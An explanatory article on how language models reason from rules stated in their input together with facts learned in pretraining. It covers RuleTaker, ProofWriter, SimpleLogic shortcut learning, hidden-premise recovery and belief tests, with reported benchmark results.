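# How language models combine stated rules with unstated knowledge, and how to recover the premises behind their answers

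## What does it mean to reason from stated rules and unstated knowledge?

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to process or produce language. People can give the model a few facts and rules in ordinary English and ask what follows from them. To answer, it can draw on both the sentences in its input and whatever it absorbed about the world during training. This lets it cope with incomplete instructions, but its answer can then depend on something the input doesn't state.

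*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that answers incorrectly that a whale has no belly button. When a user adds the sentence "A mammal has a belly button" to the input, the model gives the right answer. The input doesn't include the fact that whales are mammals, which the model learned in training.

### The parts of the inference

*Explicit knowledge* is the facts and rules that the model receives as text, such as the sentence about mammals. *Implicit knowledge* is what the model learned in training, and it is stored in the model's *parameters*, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A *fact* describes a particular thing ("John Lennon is a member of The Beatles"), while a *rule* describes a whole class ("Mammals have belly buttons"). A *rulebase* is a set of facts and if-then rules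 used to draw conclusions, and the *hypothesis* is the statement to be judged, here "A whale has a belly button".

Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are. Write W(x) for "x is a whale", M(x) for "x is a mammal" and B(x) for "x has a belly button". The input contains a single rule:

M(x) → B(x), for every x.

This does not entail W(x) → B(x). As far as the rule goes, whales could be fish, and fish could lack navels. The conclusion follows only with a second line:

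W(x) → M(x), for every x.

That second line is the *hidden premise*, a fact or rule that the answer depends on but that appears in neither the input nor the answer. Here it names a *hypernym*, a broader category that a thing belongs to.

When the second line is missing, a reasoner can follow either of two conventions that *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement that can't be proved from the database counts as false. If an airline timetable lists no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, for example, the clerk concludes that there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, a statement stays undecided until it is proved or disproved. For the whale, the closed-world answer is "false" and the strict open-world answer is "no verdict". To answer "true", a model has to do *open-world reasoning* in a broader sense, allowing that the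 stated premises may be incomplete and bringing in true facts from elsewhere.

People often leave premises out of their arguments. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an *enthymeme*. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. *Abduction* is reasoning from a conclusion back to premises that would support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often use the term to mean inference to the best explanation, but Feng and Hunter use it more narrowly to mean the search for missing premises that, together with the stated ones, entail the claim.

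### How a model arrives at "true" or "false"

Implicit knowledge enters a model mainly through *pretraining*. Developers have the network predict withheld words in enormous quantities of text and adjust its parameters to improve the predictions. For example, a network predicts words in articles about whales better if its parameters encode the fact that whales are mammals, so it can learn this without anyone entering it by hand. Models acquire a great deal of knowledge this way. *Fine-tuning* is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task, with the right answers attached.

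Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network called RoBERTa. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) used the same network to train its RuleTaker models, which learned to apply rules written in simple English. In both projects the network received one string of text containing a special opening marker, the explicit knowledge, a separator and the hypothesis, in that order. The network computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, at each word position and updates it at each layer with information from the other positions. The final vector at the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole string.

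A last calculation turns this summary into a verdict. Clark and colleagues reduced it to a single score, with anything above zero counting as "true". Talmor and colleagues produced two scores, z₁ for "true" and z₂ for "false", and converted them into a probability:

p(true) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)).

Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, give a probability of about 0.88. During fine-tuning, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. At 0.88, the penalty is about 0.13 if the hypothesis is true and about 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Newer chat models answer in words, which they choose by a similar calculation over their whole vocabulary.

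This procedure does not produce a list of premises. A network could assign a probability of 0.88 because it combined the mammal rule with a stored fact about whales, or because it had memorised a sentence about whale navels and ignored the rule.

### Why nobody could simply write the knowledge down

Older systems had the opposite problem. Their premises were all written down, but there were never enough of them. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve just by telling it things. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, counted a program as having common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it was told and what it already knew.

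McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. McCarthy wrote out 16 premises in logical notation to derive the conclusion that the man should walk to his car. For example, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. One can walk around a home and drive around a county. If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third. McCarthy argued that a machine as good as a person at finding its way around could reasonably have nearly all of the premises in memory already.

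The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who spoke in the discussion, suggested that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His main objection, which is still a strong one, was that a machine holding countless millions of facts would need some way to pick out the few that matter for this problem. He also objected that a sound argument would need many more than 16 premises, since the right action also depends on the time of the flight, the speed of the car and whether a taxi would be cheaper. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way of thinking about the kinds of reasoning involved, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose at that small scale. He also explained why he had not stored sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". With n known places there would be n(n−1)/2 of them, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and nobody memorizes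 such a list.

A quarter of a century later, McCarthy was still arguing that programs need common sense. Expert systems, which encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, were by then impressive within their fields, but McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend and usually could not detect their own limits. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, matched experts in tests of its intended use. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not illness or death. Given a case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera well before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too, but MYCIN's rules did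 not include this knowledge. McCarthy conceded that putting common sense into formal terms "has proved very difficult".

Pretraining avoids much of this labour because the model learns facts from text, but critics can't read and dispute a premise that exists only as a pattern across the network's parameters. Bar-Hillel could dispute McCarthy's premise that "at" is transitive (if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C) because McCarthy had written it down. McCarthy replied that he meant only the relation between a place and a sub-place.

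### Rigour against tolerance

Clark and colleagues wanted reasoning to be rigorous, with every conclusion justified by the information provided. They also wanted it to be "soft", tolerant of loose phrasing and of gaps that common sense would fill. They wrote that, strictly speaking, these goals conflict.

Their example is a house. Given "Buildings have roofs", a sensible reader concludes "My house has a roof", even if no sentence states that houses are buildings. But if the text does state that houses are not buildings, the reader should no longer draw that conclusion. The conventions treat the three possible inputs differently:

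| Input | Closed-world | Strict open-world | Tolerant of obvious gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings have roofs. Houses are buildings. | true | true | true |
| Buildings have roofs. | false | no verdict | true |
| Buildings have roofs. Houses are not buildings. | false | no verdict | not concluded |

The last column is the hardest to build. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed. A tolerant reasoner lacks that guarantee because it must supply implicit knowledge, such as "houses are buildings", by default and withdraw it as soon as the text contradicts it.

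Rigid conventions can produce odd conclusions. Given only the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", the closed-world models of Clark and colleagues would conclude that the car is not working, since they could not prove that it has gas. Models can also be too tolerant of loose wording. When crowdworkers rephrased the rulebases in livelier English, "Charlie is green" might become a remark about Charlie's green teeth, and a model had to treat the remark as the original fact to get the expected answer. Clark and colleagues thought this flexibility desirable but admitted that it is unjustified as a deduction.

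Unstated knowledge can also give a reason to reject a conclusion that follows from the stated rules. Suppose the premises are that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. By the textbook rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", she is in Stockholm. Anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will see that the premises conflict and reject the conclusion. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) presents 12,800 cases of this kind, each paired with an ordinary case of the same form whose conclusion is acceptable. A model got a pair right only if it rejected the first conclusion and accepted the second, so guessing would give 25%. Only one of seven models from 2024 scored above 60%. Google's Gemma-2-27b accepted every ordinary conclusion but got only 7% of the pairs right. It could complete a sentence like "Stockholm is in" with near certainty, but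 it usually failed to use such facts to reject a conclusion.

Those models are old, but newer ones also tend to judge arguments by their logical form. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 200 short arguments. The models were nearly perfect where textbook logic and everyday judgement agreed. Where the two differed, the models' agreement with everyday judgement fell sharply. For example, from the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5, classical logic lets one infer that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this inference, but the models almost always accepted it. Instructing the models to judge by plausibility and common sense moved their answers only partway towards everyday judgement.

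It would be unfair to call that a logical error, since the inference is valid. Ozeki and colleagues also assigned the everyday labels themselves, so the result shows which standard the models use by default, not which standard is right. The right standard depends on what the user wants. A lawyer asking what a contract implies may want the model to add no assumptions, while a traveller asking for directions wants it to supply whatever the question leaves out. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites evidence that the task also matters when a document contradicts what a model learned in training: the model should accept the document when asked to report what follows from it, and resist it when asked to answer from its own knowledge.

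### Combining, auditing and recovering

Getting a model to combine stated rules with unstated knowledge is a problem of training and measurement. Researchers can give the model a rule about mammals, withhold the fact "A whale is a mammal", and count how often the model answers correctly.

*Auditing* an answer means checking whether people should rely on it, which a correct verdict alone does not establish. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, point out that speakers normally save time by omitting what their audience already accepts, but that this also lets doubtful claims go unnoticed. They cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006 in which people largely accepted contestable claims without challenge when the slogans only implied them, but immediately resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them outright.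 A language model's readers can be in a similar position even if the model has no intention to mislead. If the model had assumed that whales are fish, readers would have been no more able to see that premise than the correct one.

*Recovering* the hidden premise means putting it into words so that someone can check it. Logic alone cannot identify the premise, since "If mammals have belly buttons, then whales do" would also complete the whale argument. Pastor and Oostdijk note that a conditional of this sort can make any argument valid, so validity is not enough to distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one. Even a sensible candidate such as "A whale is a mammal" may not be what the model used. An investigator can reason back from the conclusion to premises that would suffice, but this shows only what could have supported the answer. Another method is to ask the model what it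 relied on, though its account may be wrong. The investigator can also look for traces of the premise in the model's activations, which are closest to the computation itself but are vectors of numbers that someone has to interpret.

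## Can a language model apply rules written in plain English?

A model that cannot apply a complete set of rules is unlikely to succeed with an incomplete one. Clark and colleagues tested the complete case in 2020 with RuleTaker, a collection of small invented worlds. Each input contains every premise needed for the answer, and a conventional logic program can always compute that answer correctly. The facts are arbitrary ("Bob is round", "The cat chases the dog"), so knowledge of the real world doesn't help.

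### How RuleTaker works

A generator writes a random rulebase in logical notation, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. In English, part of one rulebase reads:

- Facts: Bob is big. Bob is round. Dave is green. Dave is rough.
- Rules: Big people are rough. All rough people are green. If someone is young and round then they are kind.

A formal reasoner, which is a program that applies rules exactly, then derives everything that follows. Call the set of stated facts F₀. When the rules contain no "not", each round of this *forward inference* computes

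F₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Fₖ plus the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all in Fₖ,

and the reasoner stops when a round adds nothing new. "Bob is rough" enters in round 1 and "Bob is green" in round 2. The round in which a fact first appears is its *depth*. A fact of depth 0 is already in the input, and the reader only has to look it up.

The generator next picks four kinds of hypotheses: proved facts ("Bob is green", true), their negations ("Bob is not green", false), unproved statements ("Dave is blue", false under the closed-world assumption) and the negations of those ("Dave is not blue", true). True and false answers are equally common, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Simple templates then turn the logic into English. RoBERTa is trained on the true/false labels, without the proofs.

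Rules with "not" in their conditions need a further convention, because a rulebase rarely lists what is false. RuleTaker uses *negation as failure*, which treats "not X" as true whenever the reasoner cannot prove X. This leads to the odd conclusion that the car is not working, because the condition "does not have gas" counts as met when there is no proof that the car has gas.

Under this convention, a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. In one of the test rulebases, a bird flies if it is not abnormal, and wounded birds are abnormal. If the only fact given is that Arthur is a bird, it follows that he can fly. Adding "Arthur is wounded" makes him abnormal, so that conclusion no longer follows.

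### How well the networks did

Clark and colleagues built five datasets of 100,000 examples each, with different maximum depths, and trained a separate network on each. Every network scored at least 99% on new rulebases from its own dataset. The harder test was to give the networks hypotheses deeper than any they had trained on:

| Depth of hypothesis | Trained on depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 |
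|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 36.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 71.1% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 11.4% | 43.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% |

Some of these scores are far worse than guessing because most hypotheses at the greater depths are true, and a network trained only on lookup learns to label every hypothesis false unless the input states it. Networks trained on examples up to depth 3 were almost as accurate at depth 5.

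Clark and colleagues also tested the networks on rulebases that people had written by hand, using words that never appeared in training. The networks were almost perfect on a well-known logic puzzle about birds. On the largest of four rulebases about electrical circuits, the network with the deepest training scored only 76.7%, while the one trained only to depth 1 scored 97.5%. The researchers traced nearly all of the failures to one pattern: the hypothesis was the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold, and it concerned one thing (say, a light bulb) while the conditions concerned others (a current, a circuit). Their generator had hardly ever produced such cases. A network can evidently score 99% on its own test set and still have a weakness that goes unnoticed until someone writes a rulebase that exposes it.

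Looser English was also a problem, but training largely fixed it. The best network scored 66.6% on the crowdworkers' paraphrases without having trained on any, while a network trained on other paraphrases scored 98.8%.

Implicit knowledge played some part in these results, even though the facts about Bob and Dave were invented. Clark and colleagues systematically replaced every word in one dataset with a random word, which destroyed the grammar but kept the logical pattern. After training on this version, RoBERTa scored 83.3%, against 99.3% on the English original. ESIM, an older kind of network without large-scale pretraining, scored 84.2% on the original. So pretraining seems to have helped, probably by supplying knowledge of how English sentences work. RuleTaker does not test factual knowledge, such as knowing that whales are mammals.

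### Deleting one sentence at a time

A network can give the correct label without relying on the right sentences. To test for this, Clark and colleagues took 5,904 hypotheses that were provably true in rulebases without "not", and removed the sentences of each rulebase one at a time, about 19 per rulebase. The answer should flip from true to false if every proof of the hypothesis uses the removed sentence, and otherwise stay the same.

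Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the network's answer unchanged more than 99% of the time. Deleting a sentence the proof needed flipped the answer 81% of the time, whereas a formal reasoner would have flipped it every time. In the remaining 19% of cases, the network still answered "true" without a complete proof, so something else must have been enough to produce the answer.

The same deletions can serve as a rough explanation: mark every sentence whose removal flips the answer, and treat those as the premises the network used. Clark and colleagues compared the marked sentences with the real proofs. *Precision*, the share of marked sentences that the proof really needed, averaged 98.7%. *Recall*, the share of needed sentences that the method marked, averaged 86.9%. The usual combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

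F1 = 2 × 98.7 × 86.9 / (98.7 + 86.9) ≈ 92.4.

The set of marked sentences was exactly right for more than 70% of the hypotheses. An auditor can therefore trust a marked sentence more than an unmarked one. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it can only find premises stated as sentences in the input, because it can't delete a fact stored in the network.

### Building a proof from single steps

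It would be more useful if the model wrote out the proof itself. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained T5, a larger network that produces text instead of a single score, to do this in two ways.

In the all-at-once version, T5 writes the answer and then the entire proof in a single output. In the iterative version, it derives only one new fact at a time, together with the facts and the rule that support it. If a rulebase C implies three facts I₁, I₂ and I₃, the training examples are:

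- C → I₁
- C, I₁ → I₂
- C, I₁, I₂ → I₃
- C, I₁, I₂, I₃ → "None"

At test time, a loop adds each derived fact to the input and runs the network again until the network produces "None". Suppose the input includes the facts that Charlie is blue and big. The network first derives that Charlie is kind from the rule that blue people are kind. The next run uses "Kind people are young" to derive that he is young, and another uses the rule that big, young people are quiet to derive that he is quiet. When the loop ends, the program checks whether the hypothesis is among the derived facts. If the hypothesis is "Charlie is quiet", the answer is "true", and the steps that led to that fact are the proof.

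This is why an iterative proof is closer to the model's own decisions. Each conclusion was part of the input to the next run, so the later steps depended on the earlier ones. An all-at-once proof comes after the answer and has no such connection to it. Tafjord and colleagues tested the connection by giving each step of an all-at-once proof back to the same network as a separate true/false question. For proofs of the lengths seen in training, the network's answers matched the steps of nearly every correct proof. When a network trained on proofs up to depth 3 was tested at depth 5, 27.4% of its proofs were correct, but only 13.8% were both correct and matched at every step by its separate answers.

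The guarantee is limited because, within a single step, the network still outputs its supporting fact and rule alongside the conclusion, and it could output the wrong ones. The loop shows the order of the conclusions, but the computation inside each step is as opaque as before.

A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched a valid one. With training and testing both up to depth 5, the all-at-once version got 96.2% of proofs right. PRover, an earlier system that picked out sentences and assembled them into a proof, got 87.1%. The iterative version was about as good on familiar lengths and much better elsewhere:

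| Test (closed-world) | All at once | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at depth 5, after training to depth 3 | 72.9% | 98.9% |
| Proofs at depth 5, after training to depth 3 | 27.4% | 87.8% |
| Proofs on the hand-written bird and circuit rulebases | 84.5% | 97.0% |

The iterative version answered 97.1% of questions correctly on the circuit rulebase, where RuleTaker had done poorly. Its main drawback is that it derives everything that follows from the rulebase, relevant or not, and each new fact makes the input longer. Tafjord and colleagues also trained the network to suggest a missing fact that would complete a proof.

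### Is this reasoning?

Clark and colleagues claimed only that their networks reproduced the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the networks were "actually" reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, argued that a network can score almost perfectly on such a task without having learned to reason.

They used an even simpler task, SimpleLogic. Its facts and rules apply meaningless adjectives to one person, no rule contains "not", and no proof goes deeper than six steps. They first proved that the network they studied, BERT, is powerful enough for the task. With n layers, some setting of its parameters solves every problem of up to n − 2 steps. They proved this by building such a network. Its first layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each later layer carries out one round of forward inference. The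 12-layer network they built by hand solved every problem up to depth 10.

Training did not produce those parameters. Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. In "rule-priority" sampling, they drew random facts and rules and then computed which statements were true. In "label-priority" sampling, they first decided at random which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on how it was generated. Yet at depth 6, a BERT trained on rule-priority problems scored 95.5% on new rule-priority problems and 57.3% on label-priority ones. When a BERT trained on label-priority problems was tested on rule-priority ones, its accuracy had already fallen to 66.9% at depth 1. A BERT trained on both kinds scored high on both, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% on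 problems generated by a slightly modified label-priority method.

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT had learned statistical shortcuts, one of which was the number of rules. In SimpleLogic, adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so hypotheses are more often true when there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of hypotheses were true when there were 38 rules and 92.7% when there were 80. A network can use this pattern to predict answers without applying the rules. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced most of the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

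Removing every shortcut this way is hopeless, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a proportion p of the examples with some combination of features are true. To fill a set of the original size with half true and half false examples, one has to generate

k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many examples. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts and an average rule length in a certain narrow range, p is 0.975, so k is 20. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, p rises to 0.991 and k to about 56. Each further feature makes the imbalance worse, and nobody can list all the features that a network might pick up.

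This doesn't prove that RuleTaker's networks used the same shortcuts. They were larger, and they transferred well to the bird puzzle, which did not come from a generator. But a test set from the same generator as the training set cannot rule out shortcuts. The circuit failures, and the answers that stayed the same when a proof was broken, are what we would expect if the networks relied partly on shortcuts. The iterative method doesn't fully solve the problem, since BERT sometimes failed to transfer even a single step.

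A separate objection is that RuleTaker's problems are too easy. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) pointed out in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* that random rulebases rarely contain hard problems, even when the language could express them. When they ran a standard solver on RuleTaker, the median number of truth values it had to guess and the median number of contradictions it had to back out of were both zero.

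They looked for harder cases in *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether all the statements in a set can be true together. Premises entail a hypothesis exactly when the premises and the negation of the hypothesis cannot all be true. Difficulty depends on the ratio of rules to variables, where each variable is a basic statement that can be true or false. Almost any assignment of truth values works when there are few rules per variable, and hardly any works when there are many. The hard problems lie in between, where about half of the sets are satisfiable and surface features are little help in telling which.

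Richardson and Sabharwal used this region to write new problems in RuleTaker's style, with only five to seven variables. Two networks trained on RuleTaker had scored 97.5% and 98.7% on the ordinary test, but they scored 57.7% and 59.6% on the new problems, where guessing gives 50%. The test was severe because the new problems can require trying out possibilities and backtracking, which ordinary RuleTaker problems almost never do. When Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on hard problems with 5 to 12 variables, it averaged 93.4% on new ones of the same size. It scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 variables and 51.8% on those with 50. What T5 learned worked a little beyond the sizes it was trained on, but it wasn't a general method.

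### Where rule reasoning stands

Small purpose-built networks still do very well on RuleTaker itself. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) describes one that passes its activations through the same block about five times per problem on average, without writing out any reasoning. The network reached 97.6% after training on only 5,000 examples. Since the training and test examples both came from RuleTaker, the result doesn't show whether the network relies on shortcuts.

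General chat models learn the task from instructions and a few worked examples in the input, which was not enough for some of them to apply the rules reliably. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) tested several models on 600 depth-5 problems from ProofWriter, with "true", "false" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. With ordinary written-out reasoning, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 57.8% and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 67.4%. Getting the models to number the rules and keep a running list of derived facts raised Qwen3-8B's score to 78.7% and GPT-4's to 77.1%. Some errors occurred because the models invented rules or used knowledge from pretraining that conflicted with the rules in the input.

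*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) later tested stronger models on SimpleLogic problems up to depth 11. One set had 3,600 problems in ordinary words, and another had 3,600 in which strings of random characters replaced the adjectives. GPT-5 solved every problem in both sets. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with words and 65% with random characters, and GPT-4.1 scored about 65% on both. Zhang and colleagues had observed that statistical shortcuts almost never determine the label with certainty, so a perfect score over thousands of problems is good evidence that GPT-5 was working out the answers. GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, which BERT could not do, and took about 90 hours per set, while a small network took a few minutes.

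Models differ more in accuracy on longer proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a task in which models fill in missing parts of formal proofs. As the proofs grew longer, accuracy fell only gradually among the top four models, and Gemini 3.1 barely declined. Most of the 14 weakest models had close to zero accuracy by 30 to 35 steps.

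*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) presents the most demanding of these tests. Al-Negheimish and her colleagues wrote their rulebases in the programming language Prolog instead of English, so that neither ambiguous wording nor knowledge of the world could interfere. The proof uses every rule and fact, so a model cannot skip any. To make a problem unprovable, they change one fact. A typical problem has 23 rules and 66 facts at depth 6, and more than 2,400 rules and 6,300 facts at depth 22. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

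All eight models, released between February and April 2026, were nearly perfect on the shallowest problems, but most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Input length and problem depth each lowered accuracy. Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave four of the models problems of different depths within the same 2,600-token programs. Average accuracy on plain lookup was 85.5%, compared with 99.1% in very short programs, and it fell to about 68% at depth 10 in the longer programs. A limit on output length may also have lowered some scores. The two Qwen3.5 models often reached the limit, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 typically used less than a third of their allowance.

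As the problems grew, several models increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. That answer is correct half the time. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 problems unprovable, but the summary of its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 34 of them. In 21 others, the summary treated a fact as missing when the program could prove it. The rest gave a vague argument or none. OpenAI publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have contained a better argument in some of those cases.

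## How is a model trained to fill gaps in the rules from memory?

RuleTaker supplies every premise, but Talmor and colleagues wanted a network that would combine the rules in its input with the facts in its parameters. They first taught the two skills separately, by fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100,000 RuleTaker problems, which can be solved from the input alone, and on 50,000 yes/no questions from the Twenty Questions dataset, such as "Does an aircraft fly?", which can be answered from memory alone.

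The test then required both skills, which no training example had combined. The hypothesis was that Chen would like to buy a certain animal, and the input specified how big the animal should be and ruled out fish. The network had to supply the animals' sizes and work out which were fish. It was right 91.6% of the time over 24 pairs of animals. The test was small and used one sentence pattern, though variations worked equally well. Talmor and colleagues called the procedure "alchemy" and set out to teach the combination in a more controlled way.

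### Building the examples

The new examples come from ConceptNet and WordNet, two databases of general knowledge. A program draws entries such as (whale, is a, mammal), each marked true or false, and turns them into sentences with templates. Every example uses the same type of inference, in which a property of a category carries over to its members.

For the whale, the program picks the hypernym "A whale is a mammal" and the property "A mammal has a belly button", and derives the true hypothesis "A whale has a belly button". It then adds four *distractors*, sentences that resemble the needed ones but don't support the hypothesis:

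- a property of some other category ("A fish does not have a belly button")
- a category that the whale does not belong to ("A whale is not a fish")
- another sentence about whales
- another sentence with the same predicate as the hypothesis.

To make a false hypothesis, the program starts from the fish sentence instead. A salmon is a fish and fish have no belly buttons, so "A salmon has a belly button" is false. The sentences about mammals are now the distractors.

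The distractors puzzled most reviewers of Talmor and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer worked out a good explanation. If the input contained only one property, "A mammal has a belly button", the network could answer "true" by copying it, even if it had learned nothing about whales. When the input also contains the fish sentence, the correct answer depends on whether a whale is a mammal or a fish.

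In half of the training examples, the program deletes both sentences about the whale's category. Without these deletions, the network answered "false" whenever a needed hypernym was missing, in effect applying the closed-world assumption. That would give 50% accuracy on a test with no hypernyms, since half of the hypotheses are true. The deletions taught the network not to answer "false" just because a hypernym is missing.

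There were 30,906 training examples and 1,289 test examples. The things and categories in the test examples never appeared in the training examples, so the network must have learned the facts it needed during pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

### Results with the hypernym missing

Talmor and colleagues tested the network under three conditions: without the relevant rules, with all of them, and with the properties but no hypernyms. They also tested it on part-whole relations, which its training had not covered (if a hand has cells and cells have atoms, then a hand has atoms). For comparison, they tested the earlier network, trained only on RuleTaker and Twenty Questions, and ESIM, the older kind of network without large-scale pretraining.

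| Condition | RoBERTa, hypernyms | RoBERTa, part-whole | RuleTaker + Twenty Questions, hypernyms | ESIM, hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 65.2% | 70.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| All rules stated | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 79.8% |
| Linking fact unstated | 88.8% | 86.9% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

RoBERTa scored 65.2% without the mammal rule and 88.8% with it, even though nothing in the input connected the rule to whales. The network could answer some questions correctly without the rule, but not enough to explain the higher score, since a copy trained only on bare hypotheses reached 69.7%. The gain on part-whole relations was smaller, 16 points instead of 24, but the network had not been trained on any examples of that inference.

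ESIM's scores suggest a simpler explanation for some of this. ESIM started with pretrained vectors for single words and followed rules poorly, yet it lost less than four points when the hypernyms were removed. Perhaps the vector for an animal tends to resemble the vector for its category, which would often be enough to pick the right property. RoBERTa may rely partly on the same resemblance.

The input might also have given the answer away. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the subject of the hypothesis with a nonsense word such as "foo", accuracy fell to 55.6%, so the remaining sentences revealed little. But a reviewer of their paper worried that a distractor such as "A whale eats fish" might hint at what kind of animal a whale is. The nonsense-word test doesn't rule this out, because replacing the subject also removes the connection between the hypothesis and the sentence about whales.

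### The belief test

When the hypernyms were missing, the network still got about one answer in nine wrong. Talmor and colleagues suspected that it failed where it lacked the necessary fact. To test this, they gave it each needed category statement by itself and recorded whether it answered "true" or "false". They called these answers the model's *beliefs*. For the whale, the relevant beliefs are about whether it is a mammal and whether it is a fish.

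They then sorted the test examples by whether the beliefs were correct. They also repeated the experiment with invented properties, described below.

| Beliefs needed for the example | Real properties | Invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| None wrong | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong, some right | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| None right | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| All examples | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| All examples, with the correct facts stated | 98.3% | 94.1% |

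When its beliefs were right, the network did as well with remembered facts as with stated ones. Its 13.0% accuracy when they were wrong is well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually gave the answer that would have been right if its mistaken beliefs had been true. For example, if it classes salmon as mammals, it answers that salmon have belly buttons.

That figure rests on few examples, however. About 17% of the beliefs were incorrect, and each example needed two. Let r, s and t be the shares of examples with both beliefs right, one wrong and both wrong. Then

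r + s + t = 1,

s/2 + t = 0.17,

0.997r + 0.700s + 0.130t = 0.888.

The solution is roughly r = 0.69, s = 0.28 and t = 0.03, so both beliefs were wrong in only a few dozen of the 1,289 examples. Most of the errors came from examples with one wrong belief.

Talmor and colleagues next added correct category statements to the input, but only for the 17% of facts that the network had got wrong when asked. Overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.3%, with the other facts still left for the network to supply from memory.

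A network might also know directly that whales have belly buttons, which would confuse the results, so Talmor and colleagues built the second dataset with properties that don't exist. One hypothesis is "A toucan is a group-1", and one rule is that anything that often has a wing is a group-1. Other rules involve properties that toucans lack, such as having a carapace or being bigger than a horse. In this version the program deleted every fact about the toucan and left only the rules, so there was no sentence like "A whale eats fish" to give a hint. The network couldn't have learned in pretraining whether a toucan is a group-1, but it could have learned that toucans have wings. The results were much the same as with the first dataset, and stating the facts that the network had wrong raised accuracy from 76.9% to 94.1%.

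### How much does the belief test prove?

The training data included 2,864 bare category statements, half of them true ("A whale is a mammal") and half false ("A whale is a fish"). Talmor and colleagues added them so that they could later test the network's beliefs using statements of this kind. These examples could not have taught the network the facts in the test, which involved different things and categories. But they did train it to judge category statements alongside problems that depended on such statements, which may have made the two kinds of answer agree more than they otherwise would. The belief test results therefore apply to this fine-tuned network, and we can't assume that another model's answers about whales would predict its other answers equally well.

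The test also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. It could answer both "Is a whale a mammal?" and the question about belly buttons from the resemblance between two word vectors, without retrieving a fact in a separate step. Adding the missing facts as text doesn't settle this, since we already knew that the network could use stated hypernyms almost perfectly. At most, the test shows that the separate answers are a very good guide to where the network will fail.

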